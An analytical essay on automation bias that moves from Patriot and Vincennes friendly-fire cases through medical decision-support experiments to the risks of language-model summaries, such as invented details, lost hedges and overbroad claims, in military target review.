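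Crews practiced air battles by rote, much as they practiced setting up their equipment, repeating a routine until they could do it quickly. Evaluators then tested them on that routine, so both the crews who passed and their commanders believed the crews were ready for combat. A drill in which the system's label is always right teaches people to act on labels. Personnel policy also put inexperienced soldiers in the positions where someone might have questioned a label. Hawley concludes that by 2003 the conditions for automation bias were in place.

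The British board gives this chain some support from outside Hawley's team, since it also found that crews learned to react quickly, engage early and trust the system. This support isn't quite independent, because Hawley drew on the boards of inquiry and the British and American investigators had shared information. Hawley also has a personal stake, because he had warned the Army against automatic mode in a 1992 paper. A member of the Army's investigating team later told him that the paper "predicted everything that happened", but the 1992 version was unpublished, and the laboratory's published version dates from 2005, after the shootdowns.

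A 2006 test of new Patriot software is better evidence, because it came after Hawley's team had set out its explanation. Crews preparing for the test completed their scheduled training events without reaching the required performance. During the test, friendly-fire shootdowns and the conditions that cause them were still "all-too-frequent". Hawley wrote in 2017 that similar incidents still occurred in tests, especially when events departed from the script. These results fit his account of training, but the software was also still losing and confusing tracks, so the test can't separate the effects of training from those of the software.

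Hawley calls the crews' behavior automation bias, but the term fits his own evidence awkwardly. The Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado made the check available to them, and the Army had taught them to trust the result. When people rely on a machine because they were instructed to, the main fault lies with whoever instructed them, in this case the people who wrote the doctrine and training courses. Hawley comes close to agreeing when he says the crews did what the Army had trained them to do.

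The Army has since accepted that Patriot is not always right, and instructors now teach trainees how to query its classifications. The immediate reaction in 2003 was cruder. After Patriot shot down the F/A-18, the Air Force, which had operational control of the batteries, forbade them to fire without its specific approval, even in self-defense. Approval would often have taken longer than a ballistic missile's flight allowed, so in Hawley's view the order took Patriot out of the fight. No more Iraqi missiles came, but if they had, crews might have had to hold fire despite a correct warning.

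The same kind of mistake happened on a different system in December 2024. The cruiser USS Gettysburg mistook two Navy Super Hornets returning from strikes in Yemen for anti-ship cruise missiles and fired at them, Task & Purpose reported. The ship destroyed one jet, whose crew ejected, and narrowly missed the other.

### Rival explanations and a disputed reprimand

The sociologist Charles Perrow called accidents "normal" in systems whose parts interact in ways nobody can foresee and that have no slack for recovery. He argued that such systems will have an accident sooner or later. The ghost track fits this theory well, but the Tornado shootdown fits it less well because testers already knew that Patriot could mistake aircraft for anti-radiation missiles.

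Other researchers study organizations that do dangerous work with few accidents, such as aircraft carrier deck crews. They credit experienced operators and constant wariness, and Hawley thinks that Patriot units had neither. McCarthy (2013), in *A System Theoretic Safety Analysis of Friendly Fire Prevention*, analyzes the Tornado shootdown differently. He applies a theory in which an accident can happen even if no part fails, so an investigator should ask at each level of command which safety rule was missing or unenforced, and why each decision made sense to the person who made it.

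Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist, argues that theories about how armed forces operate their systems start too late in a system's life. The Pentagon has usually bought software by the "waterfall" method, in which contractors set the requirements, then write, test and deliver the code. Operators try the product near the end, when changing its basic design costs too much. Ding's clearest example is from 1991, when a Patriot battery failed to intercept a Scud that killed 28 American soldiers at Dhahran. A timing error in the software grew worse the longer the computer ran. Specialists knew about the error and had written a fix, but gave it low priority because they doubted that crews would leave the computer on long enough for the error to matter.

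For 2003, Ding notes that identification problems had appeared in training exercises and testing and remained unsolved. He doubts that more experienced crews could have done much better with so little time and information. This may be too pessimistic about the Tornado, since the British board thought that waiting would probably have saved it. It is also hard to tell from his cases how much procurement matters. He studies three accidents with systems developed without enough input from users and one success with software developed in close contact with them, a scheduling tool that helped run the 17-day airlift from Kabul in 2021. The waterfall method also produced the Patriots that hit nine missiles out of nine. To show that it makes accidents more likely, he would need accident rates for both methods. Still, more training would not have given the crew that shot down the Tornado narrower classification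 criteria.

The Army board recommended a formal reprimand for the tactical director in the F/A-18 case because he had not terminated the engagement while the interceptor was in flight, though the board believed he had enough evidence to do so. Hawley calls this hindsight bias and thinks the reprimand was unwarranted, because the crews had acted as their training and commanders encouraged them to. In December 2004, Central Command announced that no disciplinary action was warranted, although its investigators had found that soldiers violated standard launch procedures, according to NBC News' *Navy jet misidentified before shootdown*. The public summary did not identify the procedures.

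Hawley has the better case about the launch, at least if nobody had made sure the director knew what "ready" would do. Whether he should have aborted is harder to judge, because that depends on what his displays showed in the few seconds before impact. But a reprimand would not have changed what "ready" meant to the next director in automatic mode.

### USS Vincennes

The cruiser USS Vincennes is often cited as an example of too little trust in automation, the opposite of the problem with Patriot. On July 3, 1988, it shot down Iran Air Flight 655 over the Persian Gulf, killing about 290 people. Kahn and colleagues describe this as algorithm aversion because, they argue, the crew rejected a correct identification by the ship's Aegis combat system.

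The official inquiry supports only part of that account. Its report, the U.S. Department of Defense's *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight 655* (1988), includes comments by senior officers. The ship's recordings show that Aegis accurately tracked the airliner as it climbed steadily and transmitted a civilian transponder code from takeoff. Rear Admiral William Fogarty, who led the inquiry, thought the captain might not have fired if he had relied on the system's data alone.

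But Aegis could not identify the aircraft as civilian. Admiral William Crowe, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, noted that it was "never advertised as being capable of identifying the type of aircraft". The crew had to identify the plane themselves, so they had no machine judgment to overrule. One operator entered the track as unknown and assumed hostile. Another briefly picked up a military transponder code and announced an F-14 fighter. The code may have come from a military plane on the ground at Bandar Abbas, the airfield that the airliner had just left. The operator's equipment did not automatically follow the track and may still have been querying the area around the runway.

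They did disregard data. In the last minute or so, a sailor repeatedly called out that the aircraft was descending toward the ship, while the consoles showed it climbing. The officer advising the captain on air defense passed the reports on without looking at the readout in front of him. He later said of the men who made them, "I had no reason to doubt them." The captain was following a gun battle with Iranian boats on the large shared screens, which could not show altitude.

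Ding describes another possible source of the error. Aegis had changed the airliner's track number from 4474 to 4131, and the old number may then have been reassigned to a US Navy aircraft landing on a carrier. In that case, anyone who looked up 4474 would have gotten the wrong plane's altitude. The inquiry's timeline gives this some support. About two minutes before the launch, an operator called up 4474 and got an aircraft 110 nautical miles away, flying at 448 knots. The crew later reported the airliner's speed as 445 knots, when it was about 380.

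The senior officers disagreed about blame here too. General George Crist, who headed Central Command, thought the last report of a descent "may have been pivotal" and sent the air defense adviser a letter of censure. Crowe doubted that any one report had been decisive, and the secretary of defense had the censure withdrawn on Crowe's recommendation.

Vincennes is therefore a poor example of aversion to a machine. Its officers had little time and many other things to watch, and they relied on a colleague's spoken summary even though the data it was supposed to describe was on a console within reach. The case is closer to a commander reading a paragraph about intercepts than the usual story suggests, although on the Vincennes a person produced the summary.

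### From a track label to a page of prose

A headquarters may know that its language model mistranslates a certain dialect. If it doesn't tell the reviewers, they are like the Patriot crews, who had not heard about the misclassified aircraft. If exercises score reviewers on how many nominations they clear in an hour, and every practice nomination is sound, the reviewers will learn to trust the model as those crews learned to trust the Patriot.

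Two summaries that rest on the same intercept can also create false agreement, reassuring a commander as the two batteries' reports reassured the command center. Reviewers can also misunderstand what an action will do. If marking a nomination "reviewed" also moves it into the strike plan, a reviewer who means only "I have read this" makes much the same mistake as the tactical director.

People who review a language model's intelligence summaries usually have more time than the Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado. That crew believed a missile was about to hit them, and waiting could have killed them. Delaying a planned strike on a building by an hour may do no harm, so a reviewer has less excuse for not checking the summary. Some targets leave less time, such as a missile launcher that is about to move.

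A page of prose also holds much more information than a symbol. The Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado couldn't tell from the symbol that the track was descending toward a coalition air base, a fact that might have made them hesitate. A written summary could have included that fact, but it could also have mentioned only the rapid approach, the falling altitude and the silent transponder, and still read like a careful assessment of all the evidence.

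Mistakes also come to light differently. When a friendly aircraft doesn't return, its own side searches for it. Several inquiries had examined Patriot within two years of the Tornado's loss. After a strike on the wrong house, the people who could have corrected the summary may be dead, and the summary may stay on file as a source for the next summary.

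## What doctors do when decision support is wrong

The boards that investigated the Patriot shootdowns could only estimate how much the crews' trust in the system had contributed. Medical researchers can measure the effect of such trust because they have X-rays and case histories with known diagnoses. They can give the same case to one group of doctors with wrong advice and to another with no advice, although some of the best-known experiments left out the group with no advice.

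### How many errors the software adds

*Automation bias* (Goddard, Roudsari and Wyatt, 2011) reviewed 74 papers, selected from 13,821 in aviation, medicine and other fields. Most of the 74 found that people did better overall with decision support. Goddard's doctoral thesis, *Automation Bias and Prescribing Decision Support* (2012), describes the review in detail and pools four experiments that had a comparison group to estimate the harm when the support is wrong.

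Goddard combined the results of four studies. In three of them, doctors read electrocardiograms, tracings of the heart's electrical activity, with or without a computer's wrong interpretation. In the fourth, nurses looked for mistakes in drug orders that were either computer-generated or handwritten. People who saw the computer's output made the error in 231 of 427 cases (54 percent), compared with 172 of 407 (42 percent) for people who didn't. After weighting the studies, Goddard estimated that the risk of error with the computer's output was 1.26 times the risk without it, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 1.11 to 1.44.

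So wrong output added about 12 errors per 100 cases, and the other 42 would have happened anyway. Tracings that a computer misreads are presumably hard for people too. Attributing the full 54 percent error rate to the software would overstate its effect more than fourfold. The nurses' experiment fits poorly with the others because a typed order isn't really advice, but leaving it out barely changes the ratio.

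Goddard also found four studies in which people gave up a right answer for a wrong one after consulting software in 6 to 11 percent of cases. The same studies also recorded gains. In one, doctors corrected a wrong diagnosis in 12 percent of cases and replaced a right one with a wrong one in 6 percent. In another, the share of right answers rose from 29 to 50 percent, although 7 percent of answers went from right to wrong. These percentages are shares of all cases, including those in which the software was right, and researchers rarely reported how often it was wrong. A hospital therefore can't use a figure of 6 percent to estimate how likely a doctor is to follow a particular piece of bad advice.

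### Verification cost

*Automation bias and verification complexity* (Lyell and Coiera, 2017) examined 40 studies, six of them in health care, and rated each task by how complex it was to verify the automation. It found that automation bias occurred even when people had only one task, typically a diagnosis, if the output was hard to verify. Most human-factors researchers had long thought that the bias occurred only when people did several tasks at once, as Skitka's students did when they steered and watched gauges.

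This is the main evidence that the effort of checking matters, but it is suggestive at best, because few of the 40 studies reported whether errors were significantly more common than in a control group. Lyell and Coiera think the underlying cause is cognitive load, the amount a person has to hold in mind while deciding. *Automation bias in electronic prescribing* reports a later experiment with 120 medical students that does not fit that explanation very well. Wrong decision support raised omission errors by between a quarter and a third, and students made more than half of the possible commission errors, but harder cases and interruptions made no difference to the bias.

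Students given incorrect decision support opened the relevant drug references less often than students without support, and those who spent less time on the references made more errors. So the bias may depend less on how much people have to think about than on whether they start checking. That possibility is worrying for intelligence summaries, because making a summary shorter and easier to read reduces the load without giving anyone a reason to open the source reports.

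### Radiologists and an AI that did not exist

The most widely quoted medical figures come from *Automation Bias in Mammography* (Dratsch, Chen and colleagues, 2023), an experiment in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, a standard scale of how suspicious a breast image looks. Each image came with a suggested rating that the radiologists believed came from an AI but the researchers had chosen. The first ten suggested ratings were all correct, which gave the radiologists reason to trust the system, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

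A smaller study, *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, had nine readers examine 20 brain scans twice, once with AI and once without. On some scans the AI had marked an aneurysm, a bulge in an artery, where there was none. The table gives both sets of results by reader experience.

| Readers' experience | Mammograms rated correctly, right suggestion | Mammograms rated correctly, wrong suggestion | Brain scans called unremarkable, no AI | Brain scans called unremarkable, false AI finding |
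|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% | 63.3% | 23.3% |
| Moderate | 81.3% | 24.8% | 60.0% | 46.7% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% | 63.3% | 63.3% |

Even very experienced radiologists rated fewer than half of the mammograms correctly when the suggestion was wrong. But the published figures only compare ratings made with right and wrong suggestions, not ratings made without one. If the 12 images with wrong suggestions were unusually hard, some of the drop in accuracy would have occurred without AI. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a critical review, adds that the study measured reactions to a simulated system, so its figures don't transfer directly to practice.

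The aneurysm study includes the baseline that the other study lacks, and its very experienced readers' results did not change from that baseline at all. Each of its percentages rests on only 30 readings, so this is weak evidence that experience gives full protection. Together, the two studies make it likely that experience helps, but nobody has established how much. The experience also has to be in the task itself. An officer with 20 years in artillery may be a novice at judging translated intercepts.

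Both studies mainly concern how readers respond to a suggestion on the screen. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* reports an experiment on omission errors. When the AI failed to flag a cancer, the median share of cancers that readers found fell from 71 to 39 percent. Eye tracking showed that they looked at these cases less. This supports Skitka's conclusion that people with automated aids stop searching too early. The readers had the whole image in front of them, and checking it would have taken a few seconds.

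Readers can sometimes dismiss a machine's mistakes easily. Goddard describes a study in which software for reading scans caused no automation bias, mostly because its false alarms looked different from human mistakes. Language models offer less of this protection because their wrong sentences usually look like ones a competent colleague could have written.

### Planted errors in a language model's advice

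*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* describes a 2025 trial with 44 physicians in Pakistan. All had completed a 20-hour course on language models that covered how to evaluate their output critically. They had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o. About 70 percent did so, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*. For half the physicians, the researchers had planted serious errors in three of the six recommendations.

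Graders who didn't know each physician's group gave the group with planted errors an average of 73.3 percent for diagnostic reasoning, against 84.9 percent for the comparison group. After statistical adjustment, the gap was 14 points. These scores cover all six cases, but both groups received sound advice on three of them. If the planted errors didn't affect scores on those three, the gap on the cases with errors was about 28 points. No group worked without ChatGPT, so part of that gap comes from good advice that only the comparison group received.

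*Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* reports a 2026 trial that used a similar design with 72 physicians and ChatGPT-5.1. Both groups received the planted errors, and one group also saw ratings of how accurate the advice was likely to be. That group scored 7.6 points higher. The trial tested whether the ratings help, so it can't show how large the bias was without them.

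In *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* (Cusacovich, Pinilla and Garcia Castro, 2026), thirteen Spanish family doctors held 260 spoken consultations with simulated patients. In some, an assistant built on GPT-4o displayed possible diagnoses as the conversation went on. In the rest, the assistant ran without the doctor seeing it, which gave the researchers a proper baseline because they still knew what it would have suggested.

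When the assistant was wrong, doctors who could see it gave the same wrong diagnosis 55.8 percent of the time, compared with 38.8 percent for doctors who couldn't. By this estimate, about 70 percent of the agreement with wrong advice would have happened without the advice, similar to the proportion in Goddard's pooled experiments. The 17-point difference was not statistically significant, and so few doctors took part that the true effect could be zero or much larger. Doctors included the right diagnosis in their three best guesses in 74.6 percent of cases with the assistant visible and 62.3 percent without it. At least one author is affiliated with the company that makes the assistant.

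### When the citation seems to agree

Linking each answer to its sources is an obvious way to make checking easier. *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (Chanda, Wies and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 46 physicians in dermatology. Each answered 16 questions alone, then saw a language model's answer with the passages it cited, judged whether those passages supported it, and could revise their own answer. The model made enough errors that the researchers did not need to plant any.

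The physicians' accuracy rose from 70.8 to 82.6 percent. They corrected 110 wrong answers but changed 23 right ones to wrong ones. When their own answer was wrong and the model's was correct, they adopted the model's only 64.3 percent of the time.

In 48 cases, the physician had been right and the model was wrong. Physicians kept their answer in 23 of the 25 cases where they thought none of the cited passages supported the model, but in only 8 of the 23 where they thought at least one did. These numbers are small, and the researchers did not assign supportive citations at random, so the questions with plausible citations may also have been harder. Still, the physicians had to judge the evidence on the screen before they could go on, so a failure to open the sources doesn't explain their mistakes.

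A reviewer who clicks through from a summary to an intercept could have the same experience. Suppose the summary says that the port compound received missiles, and the linked intercept mentions "the long crates". The intercept seems to confirm the summary, so the reviewer may not ask what else comes in long crates. A link makes the summary easier to check, but that helps little if the check can't reveal the error.

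The form of the answer also matters. In *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026) gave 101 American radiologists 20 cases each. Some worked alone, while others received GPT-4's best diagnosis, a ranked list of five diagnoses, or a diagnosis with step-by-step reasoning. Radiologists who received the reasoning were right 12.2 percentage points more often than those who worked alone.

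Listing alternative diagnoses seems to have discouraged doubt. When the diagnosis at the top of the list was wrong, radiologists agreed with it in 63 to 80 percent of cases, depending on whether its explanation was sound. They agreed with a wrong diagnosis in 25 to 31 percent of cases when it was the only one given, and in 30 percent when it came with step-by-step reasoning. GPT-4 made different mistakes in each format, and some radiologists would have made the same mistakes without it, but the differences are large enough to take seriously.

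These results favor written reasoning, but explanations do not always prevent errors. *AI Consilium* (2026) cites an experiment by Jabbour and colleagues in which systematically biased AI advice made clinicians less accurate, even when it came with visual explanations. Perhaps a reader can spot a bad step in an argument more easily than a misplaced highlight on an X-ray. Even then, written reasoning would help only with models whose mistakes show up in it.

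### Warnings that doctors stop reading

Doctors also ignore software when it is right. Hospital systems warn them when they order a drug that might interact with another or that the patient may be allergic to. In a 2006 research review, *Overriding of Drug Safety Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry*, van der Sijs, Aarts and colleagues found that clinicians overrode 49 to 96 percent of these alerts.

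A high override rate can be reasonable, because many alerts are trivial. Nanji, Slight and colleagues (2014) found in *Overrides of medication-related clinical decision support alerts in outpatients* that clinicians overrode 52.6 percent of 157,483 alerts. The researchers judged 53 percent of a sample of these overrides appropriate. If the sample was representative, clinicians wrongly dismissed about a quarter of all the alerts. In alert fatigue, clinicians who are used to rightly dismissing trivial alerts also dismiss important ones.

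The Epic sepsis model shows how software can create that habit. Epic is the largest American vendor of hospital records software, and its model calculates a patient's risk of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Many hospitals adopted it before outsiders had published much about how well it worked. *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model in Hospitalized Patients* (Wong, Otles and colleagues, 2021) checked it against 38,455 hospitalizations at the University of Michigan.

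At the threshold they tested, the model raised an alert for 6,971 of those hospitalizations, or 18 percent. Sepsis developed in 2,552, of which the model caught 843 and missed 1,709, or two thirds. A doctor would have had to check about eight flagged patients to find one with sepsis. Only 183 of the patients it caught had not already received timely antibiotics, so doctors had already acted in most of the other cases. Wong and colleagues did not measure how doctors reacted to the alerts, but a doctor who learned to discount them would have been right about most of them.

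The same model can also cause omission errors, if staff take the absence of a flag as a sign that a patient is safe.

Doctors have sometimes failed to use good advice from language models even when they weren't flooded with alerts. *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (Goh, Gallo and colleagues, 2024) reports a trial with 50 physicians. According to *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI*, physicians with access to a language model had a median score of 76 percent, compared with 74 percent for those with conventional resources. The model alone scored 16 points higher than the physicians with conventional resources. Either algorithm aversion or unskilled prompting would explain this. *AI Consilium* reports that in a 2026 trial by Everett and colleagues, AI improved doctors' diagnoses, but doctors working with it were still not clearly better than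 the AI alone.

### Why the Swedish screening trial went well

The strongest evidence in favor of decision support comes from a randomized trial of about 106,000 women in Sweden. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening...* (Gommers et al., The Lancet, January 2026) reports that radiologists with AI detected 80.5 percent of cancers at screening, compared with 73.8 percent when two radiologists read every mammogram without AI. False alarms were no more common with AI. Interim results had also shown that AI cut the radiologists' reading workload by 44 percent, according to ecancer.

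The main outcome was interval cancer, which is cancer diagnosed between a clear screening and the next one. It was 12 percent less common in the AI group. That difference was not statistically significant, but the trial did show that AI-supported screening was no worse, which was its aim.

The workflow differed from the one in the Dratsch experiment. The software gave each mammogram a risk score and marked suspicious spots. One radiologist read the mammograms with lower scores, and two read those with the highest. If a score was too low, usually only one radiologist read the mammogram, but that radiologist still looked at all of it. If a radiologist wrongly accepted a mark, the woman came back for more images and perhaps a biopsy, which could correct the mistake before surgery. The software was also a real product that was usually right, whereas the Dratsch experiment used 40 suggestions,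 12 of them deliberately wrong.

Automation bias may well have occurred in the trial. Some radiologists probably passed over a cancer because the score was low. The trial measured the net result, and the software helped radiologists find more cancers than it led them to miss.

A different setup can change the balance between missed cancers and false alarms. *Reader bias in breast cancer screening related to cancer prevalence* reports an experiment on a sample with far more cancers than ordinary screening. AI support lowered the share of cancers found by 7 percent, raised the share of healthy women correctly cleared by 28 percent, and cut average reading time from 21 seconds to 13. The readers may have used the AI mainly as a reason to move on to the next case.

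*An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* reports a randomized trial in which some patients used a chatbot called PreA before seeing a specialist. If the specialists had copied its assessments, their notes on these patients should have looked different from their notes on patients who hadn't used it. A classifier did little better than chance at telling the two sets apart, and the researchers found no significant differences in diagnoses, tests or treatment plans. These results are evidence against wholesale copying, but they don't show what the specialists did when the chatbot was wrong, which a comparison of all notes could easily hide.

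### What carries over to targeting

Like these doctors, reviewers of target nominations are trained, work under time pressure, and receive fluent advice that is usually right, so there is no obvious reason why they should be immune to automation bias. They face real consequences, unlike a doctor with an invented patient, and that might make them more careful, but Goddard's review found mixed evidence on this. In two studies, people whom the researchers held accountable for their decisions were more vigilant, but in a third only those who already felt accountable did better.

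Automation bias and alert fatigue could also reinforce each other in targeting. A doctor who ignores a drug alert goes ahead with their own plan. Suppose instead that software nominates the port compound and attaches a warning about possible civilians, as it does to nearly every nomination. A reviewer with automation bias accepts the nomination, and one with alert fatigue clicks past the warning, so both errors lead to a strike.

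Unlike a patient, who wants the doctor to find the right diagnosis, an enemy wants the analyst to be wrong and can build decoys, send false messages or park missile trucks beside apartment blocks. An armed force that learns what a model looks for can change its appearance within days, whereas a tumor does not change in response to new radiology software. An error rate measured in an exercise a year earlier may therefore greatly understate the error rate in a war.

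Secrecy makes checking harder for both outsiders and internal reviewers. Outsiders don't have the kind of access to a classified targeting system that let Michigan researchers publish an unflattering study of a commercial sepsis model. Inside the headquarters, a reviewer may not be cleared to see the intercept behind a summary, and so can't check the summary against it, however much they want to.

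Mistakes also have very different costs. Suppose a person working alone is right with probability a, the software is wrong with probability p, and the two err independently. At the rates that Chanda and colleagues measured, people adopt 64.3 percent of the correct advice that would fix a mistake, and abandon 35.4 percent of their own right answers when the advice is wrong. The software then does more good than harm as long as

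(1 − a) × (1 − p) × 0.643 > a × p × 0.354 × k

where k is how many times worse it is to spoil a right decision than to leave a wrong one uncorrected. With their physicians' unaided accuracy of 70.8 percent and k = 1, the software helps until it is wrong about 43 percent of the time. If a strike on the wrong house is ten times as bad as a missed chance to hit a valid target, the limit falls to 7 percent. The calculation is rough, because hard cases fool people and software alike, and people might grow warier of worse software. But it explains how the same behavior can be acceptable in a dermatology clinic and unacceptable in a strike cell.

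To use such a limit, a headquarters would have to know how often its software is wrong. Hospitals can find this out because biopsies show whether a suspected cancer was real, and missed cancers eventually cause symptoms. An image taken after a strike can confirm that a compound was destroyed but may not show whether it ever held missiles.

Doctors may fail to notice an AI's mistakes even when they can see how patients fare. DHInsights' *Research suggests that doctors trust AI over evidence* (2026) describes two experiments by the psychologist Aranzazu Viñas and colleagues, in which an AI wrongly sorted patients with an invented disease by whether they were highly sensitive to a treatment. The doctors then saw each patient's outcome. In the first experiment, the treatment worked equally well in both groups, but the doctors judged it more effective in the patients the AI labeled sensitive.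 In the second, patients recovered just as often without the treatment, and the doctors failed to notice that it did nothing.

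## What is lost when a model summarizes or translates intelligence

In most of the medical experiments, doctors saw the X-ray or the case history along with the machine's advice, but an intelligence summary usually replaces the evidence. To write it, the model has to choose which source reports to use, decide which of them describe the same thing, and reword them.

Someone who reads only a written summary can easily feel that they have read the whole file, because the summary includes places, dates and descriptions of what people did. A numerical score also leaves out the evidence, but the omission is obvious. Israel's Lavender software, for example, rates people from 0 to 100 by how likely they are to be militants, and someone who sees a score of 83 knows they haven't seen the intercepts behind it.

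*Large Language Models Hallucination* (2025), a survey, distinguishes extractive summaries, which copy the most important sentences, from abstractive ones, which paraphrase them. Paraphrasing is more likely to introduce false statements. Copying avoids most of that risk, but a copied sentence can still mislead if the summary omits the next sentence, which retracts it.

In *The Triage Trap*, Talbert (2026) worries more about which information software selects than about how it words that information. Talbert, an Army Reserve officer and data scientist, describes systems that show a commander one "best" target after filtering out the alternatives. He insists that this is not automation bias, which he defines as giving too much weight to one of several visible options. That definition leaves out omission errors, which do count as automation bias if the reviewer could have opened the other reports.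 For cases in which the software never showed that other reports existed, Talbert wants military doctrine to specify when it must show competing hypotheses, even if that takes longer.

### Invented content

Some statements in a summary have no basis in the source. *Cross-platform epistemic verification for improving factual reliability in AI-generated news summarization* (2026) lists the usual kinds as unsupported names, relationships, dates and quantities. All of them matter in a target file, where a summary might name the wrong owner for a compound or report three launchers instead of one.

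The best-known rates come from Vectara, a company that sells software for detecting such statements. In late 2025 it had models summarize more than 7,700 articles, some of them over 20,000 words long, and instructed them to use only the text provided and not to infer anything. Its own detection model judged each summary. The best performer, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, was unfaithful in 3.3 percent of its summaries. GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Grok 4 all exceeded 10 percent, and Gemini 3 Pro reached 13.6 percent, although it was among the strongest reasoning models of the time. Longer and more technical articles led to more errors.

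These are percentages of summaries, not of sentences, and a target file can draw on several summaries. If it draws on five, each with a 10 percent chance of being unfaithful, and their errors are independent, the chance that at least one is unfaithful is 1 − 0.9⁵, or 41 percent, though many of those errors would be harmless.

It is hard to tell how much newer models have improved. Vectara replaced its easier test because the best models had bunched together at the top, which suggests that short, simple texts no longer cause them much trouble. *The Hallucination Showdown* (Intelligibberish, 2026) reports that on the harder test in March 2026, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 10.4 percent, an improvement of about three points, while Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 was still above 10 percent, at 10.6.

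The rates also depend on who or what judges the answers. *Benchmarking LLM Faithfulness in RAG with Evolving Leaderboards* introduced a second method from Vectara, in which a language model judges summaries and other document-based answers using examples that people have marked. The *EMNLP 2025 FaithJudge Poster* (2025) gives rates from 6.3 percent for Gemini 2.5 Flash to 20.7 percent for an open model from Alibaba.

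The kind of error matters as much as the rate. *HALoGEN* (2025) classified false statements in model-written summaries and found few grammatical mistakes but many wrong entities or predicates, such as the wrong person, or the right person doing the wrong thing. Smaller models produced most of the material that had no basis in the source, although that finding rests on only 17 errors. Larger models may therefore invent less and misattribute more. A reviewer is unlikely to notice an error such as the right truck placed at the wrong gate.

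Spot checks can also give false reassurance. *Hallucinate at the Last in Long Response Generation* (2025) reports that invented content is more common toward the end of long summaries, so a reviewer who checks only the first few sentences has checked the part least likely to contain it.

### Lost caveats and dates

Doctors, like intelligence analysts, use phrases such as "possible" and "cannot exclude" to show how certain they are, and other people act on those words. In *Possible or Definite?*, Du, Lu and Qu (2026) collected 1,200 clinical documents containing 9,184 findings marked with such phrases. They had three 2025 models, GPT-OSS-120B, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Haiku 4.5, write handover summaries for other clinicians.

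The summaries kept 50 to 55 percent of the findings. Some omission is expected in a summary, but only 43 to 46 percent of the findings that were kept had their original degree of certainty, and 38 to 42 percent had become flat assertions. The models added doubt only about 2 percent of the time. Together, these rates mean that about a quarter or fewer of the original findings reached the reader with their certainty unchanged.

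The scoring method may account for some of this loss. An automated search located each finding in the summary by matching words and concepts, so unusual paraphrases could have caused scoring errors. About a third of the qualifying phrases were also firm denials, such as "no evidence of", rather than hedges. Yet even if half the findings scored as flat assertions were scored wrongly, a fifth of the findings that survived would have lost their qualifying phrase.

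When Du and colleagues told the models to keep uncertain statements uncertain, the share with the right degree of certainty rose substantially, to between 56 and 63 percent, and flat assertions fell to between 24 and 29 percent. Gemini 2.5 Flash also correctly identified the degree of certainty 78 percent of the time when asked directly. The models seem to identify most hedges but drop them while writing, so a second pass that checks only for missing hedges might restore some of them.

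Summarizing may remove more of the uncertainty from speech than from writing. *Effects of Transcript Compression on LLM-based Medical Misinformation Detection* (2026) examined summaries of spoken Japanese videos and found that conversational hedges became rarer, while formal hedges increased by a smaller amount. People on an intercepted phone call rarely use formal hedges, so a summary can easily turn "I guess he's back, somebody saw his car" into "he has returned".

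A date is also a caveat, because a statement about a building that was true when someone made it may not be true now. A summary can hide the statement's age by changing "was" to "is", even if it keeps the date.

### Claims wider than the evidence

Peters and Chin-Yee (2025) looked for that change of tense in 4,900 summaries by ten models in *Generalization Bias in Large Language Model Summarization of Scientific Research*. They also looked for dropped quantities, where a finding about some patients becomes a finding about patients, and for descriptions turned into recommendations. All three changes could occur in a summary of a target file. Trucks that parked by the shed in May could become trucks that park there, two men with rifles could become armed men, and a report that a strike would spare the clinic could become advice to strike.

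ChatGPT-4o, DeepSeek and Llama 3.3 70B broadened the conclusions in 26 to 73 percent of cases, depending on the model and the instructions. For Claude models, the figure ranged from slightly below zero to 20 percent, where a negative figure means fewer broad conclusions than in the original texts. The researchers counted departures from the original without judging whether the broader claims were true, and some departures were probably harmless.

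Telling the models not to introduce any inaccuracies made things worse, roughly doubling the odds of a broad conclusion. DeepSeek's rate rose from 26 to 67 percent. This seems to conflict with Du's result, perhaps because Du and colleagues named the thing to preserve, while a general request for accuracy gives a model nothing specific to do. That explanation is a guess, since the models and tasks also differed. Whatever the reason, a headquarters has to test an accuracy instruction in its template and can't assume that it helps.

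Peters and Chin-Yee also found that newer models tended to do worse than older ones, with ChatGPT-4.5 as an exception and Claude largely unaffected. They suspect that the people who rate answers during training prefer confident, widely applicable ones. Developers of intelligence tools may have similar preferences. *CyberThreat-Eval* (2026), a test covering reports on computer attacks, aims for summaries "significantly richer and more actionable than the original sources alone". Its models can search for more material, so the added detail is not necessarily invented. But if developers reward actionable text without also penalizing overstatement, their models will probably overstate.

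No single score measures all of this. Claude 3.7 Sonnet was among the more careful models in the study of broad claims, yet its error rate on the FaithJudge test was 16 percent, worse than eight of the other eleven models listed. These tests used science papers, news and business documents, not intelligence reports. In Defense One's *The real danger of military AI isn’t killer robots*, an Anthropic official said the company's chief worry was that it had not validated its model for compiling target lists.

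### One origin, several reports

If an informant talks to two agencies and a third repeats what one of them wrote, the folder holds three documents based on a single observation. An experienced analyst may notice the same odd phrase in all three and suspect a common origin. A model that rewords the documents removes that clue. Morteza Dehghani, a computer scientist at the University of Southern California, told Defense One that model-written text "washes away signals about who the author is".

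A language model can easily make one account look like several separate sources. For the experiments in *Incentive-Aligned Multi-Source LLM Summaries* (2025), researchers had a model rewrite a reference passage as, for example, part of a blog post, changing the tone and sentence structure while keeping every name, date and number. An enemy could do the same with a false story.

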